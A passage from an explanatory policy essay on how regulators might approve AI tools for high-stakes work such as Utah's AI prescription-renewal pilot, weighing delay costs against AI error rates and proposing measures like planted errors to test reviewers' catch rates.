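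Regulators could ask organisations to report how people use a tool after it is approved, such as how often staff open the original document or reject a suggestion. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since staff should rarely need to reject an accurate tool's suggestions, but they could still reveal a change in use. If the share of applications that recruiters open falls from 95% to 30% in a year, someone should find out what the unopened applications contain.

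### What a strict gate costs

Strict testing requirements can also do harm, because patients go without the tool while testing continues. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and attributed about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as cost and expired prescriptions. The company benefits from a high estimate, and AI renewals would remove only some of those obstacles. But a patient who runs out of a blood pressure drug and can't reach a doctor is at risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in a document on its pilots that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care.

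The existing system is not a high standard to beat. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. An AI system that asks every patient about side effects might find problems that a hurried doctor would miss. An approval process that demands near-perfection from the AI but doesn't measure how well doctors do could keep the worse of the two in place. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have access to patients' health records, it examined what information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

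Whether a delay does more harm than good depends on the AI's error rate, which the gate is there to measure. Suppose there are 100,000 renewal requests a year, delays in getting a renewal seriously harm one patient in 1,000, and AI would prevent half of those cases, sparing 50 patients. If the AI's own errors seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, it would injure ten, and delaying its use for a year would do more harm than good. If they harmed one in 1,000, it would injure 100, and the delay would prevent more harm than it caused. Even reviewing 1,250 renewals and finding no harmful errors would not be enough to distinguish these two rates.

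A phased pilot partly avoids this drawback. While doctors review every renewal, patients can already apply at night or in their own language, and the state can collect evidence. Doctors save little time in that phase, so the company has a reason to want the phase to end.

### What a sound gate would measure

Clearing an AI tool for decisions where errors do serious harm would require measuring its error rate on the new cases, the share of its errors that the people checking it will catch, and how much of the harm from an uncaught error can be undone.

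Measuring the error rate requires cases from the new use and checkers who are more thorough than the everyday reviewers. For prescription renewals, these checkers would interview some patients again to find out what the AI had failed to ask. The sample should include enough of the most dangerous cases to estimate their error rate separately, and the test should be repeated after any major change to the software. When the final outcome matters more than individual errors, a randomised trial like the Swedish one on breast screening is even better, but it can take years.

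The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Airport security has long done this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and recording whether the screener reacts. A hospital could insert wrong doses into draft notes, then remove any the doctors missed before the notes entered patients' records. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes, including missing facts, and should be rare, because people who expect an error in every tenth note will look harder than usual.

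Testing takes a long time when errors are rare, and a short test gives an imprecise result. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 78% to 97%. With that range, the tolerable error rate would be between about 0.2% and 1.3% in the first worked example, where an uncaught error in a filed summary costs $20,000 and the surgery gains $8 per summary after paying for the check.

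The surgery has to combine the two measurements. Suppose it also has 300 clean summaries, which are consistent with an error rate of up to 1%. In the worst case, with a catch rate of 78%, errors would cost an average of $44 per summary, more than the $8 gain. The tool might be good, but the surgery could not know that yet. With the same catch rate, it would need about 1,650 clean summaries to be reasonably confident of breaking even. It should also repeat the planted-error test after six months, because the catch rate may fall as staff get used to the tool.

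Whether an error can be undone depends on how soon someone notices it. A doctor who reviews a renewal the next day can cancel it at the pharmacy or call the patient, who may have taken only one tablet. If nobody reviews it, the patient may keep taking the drug until the supply runs out. Utah's agreement allows renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. Starting with 30 days for the riskiest drugs would bring those patients back for another set of questions two months sooner than a 90-day renewal would.
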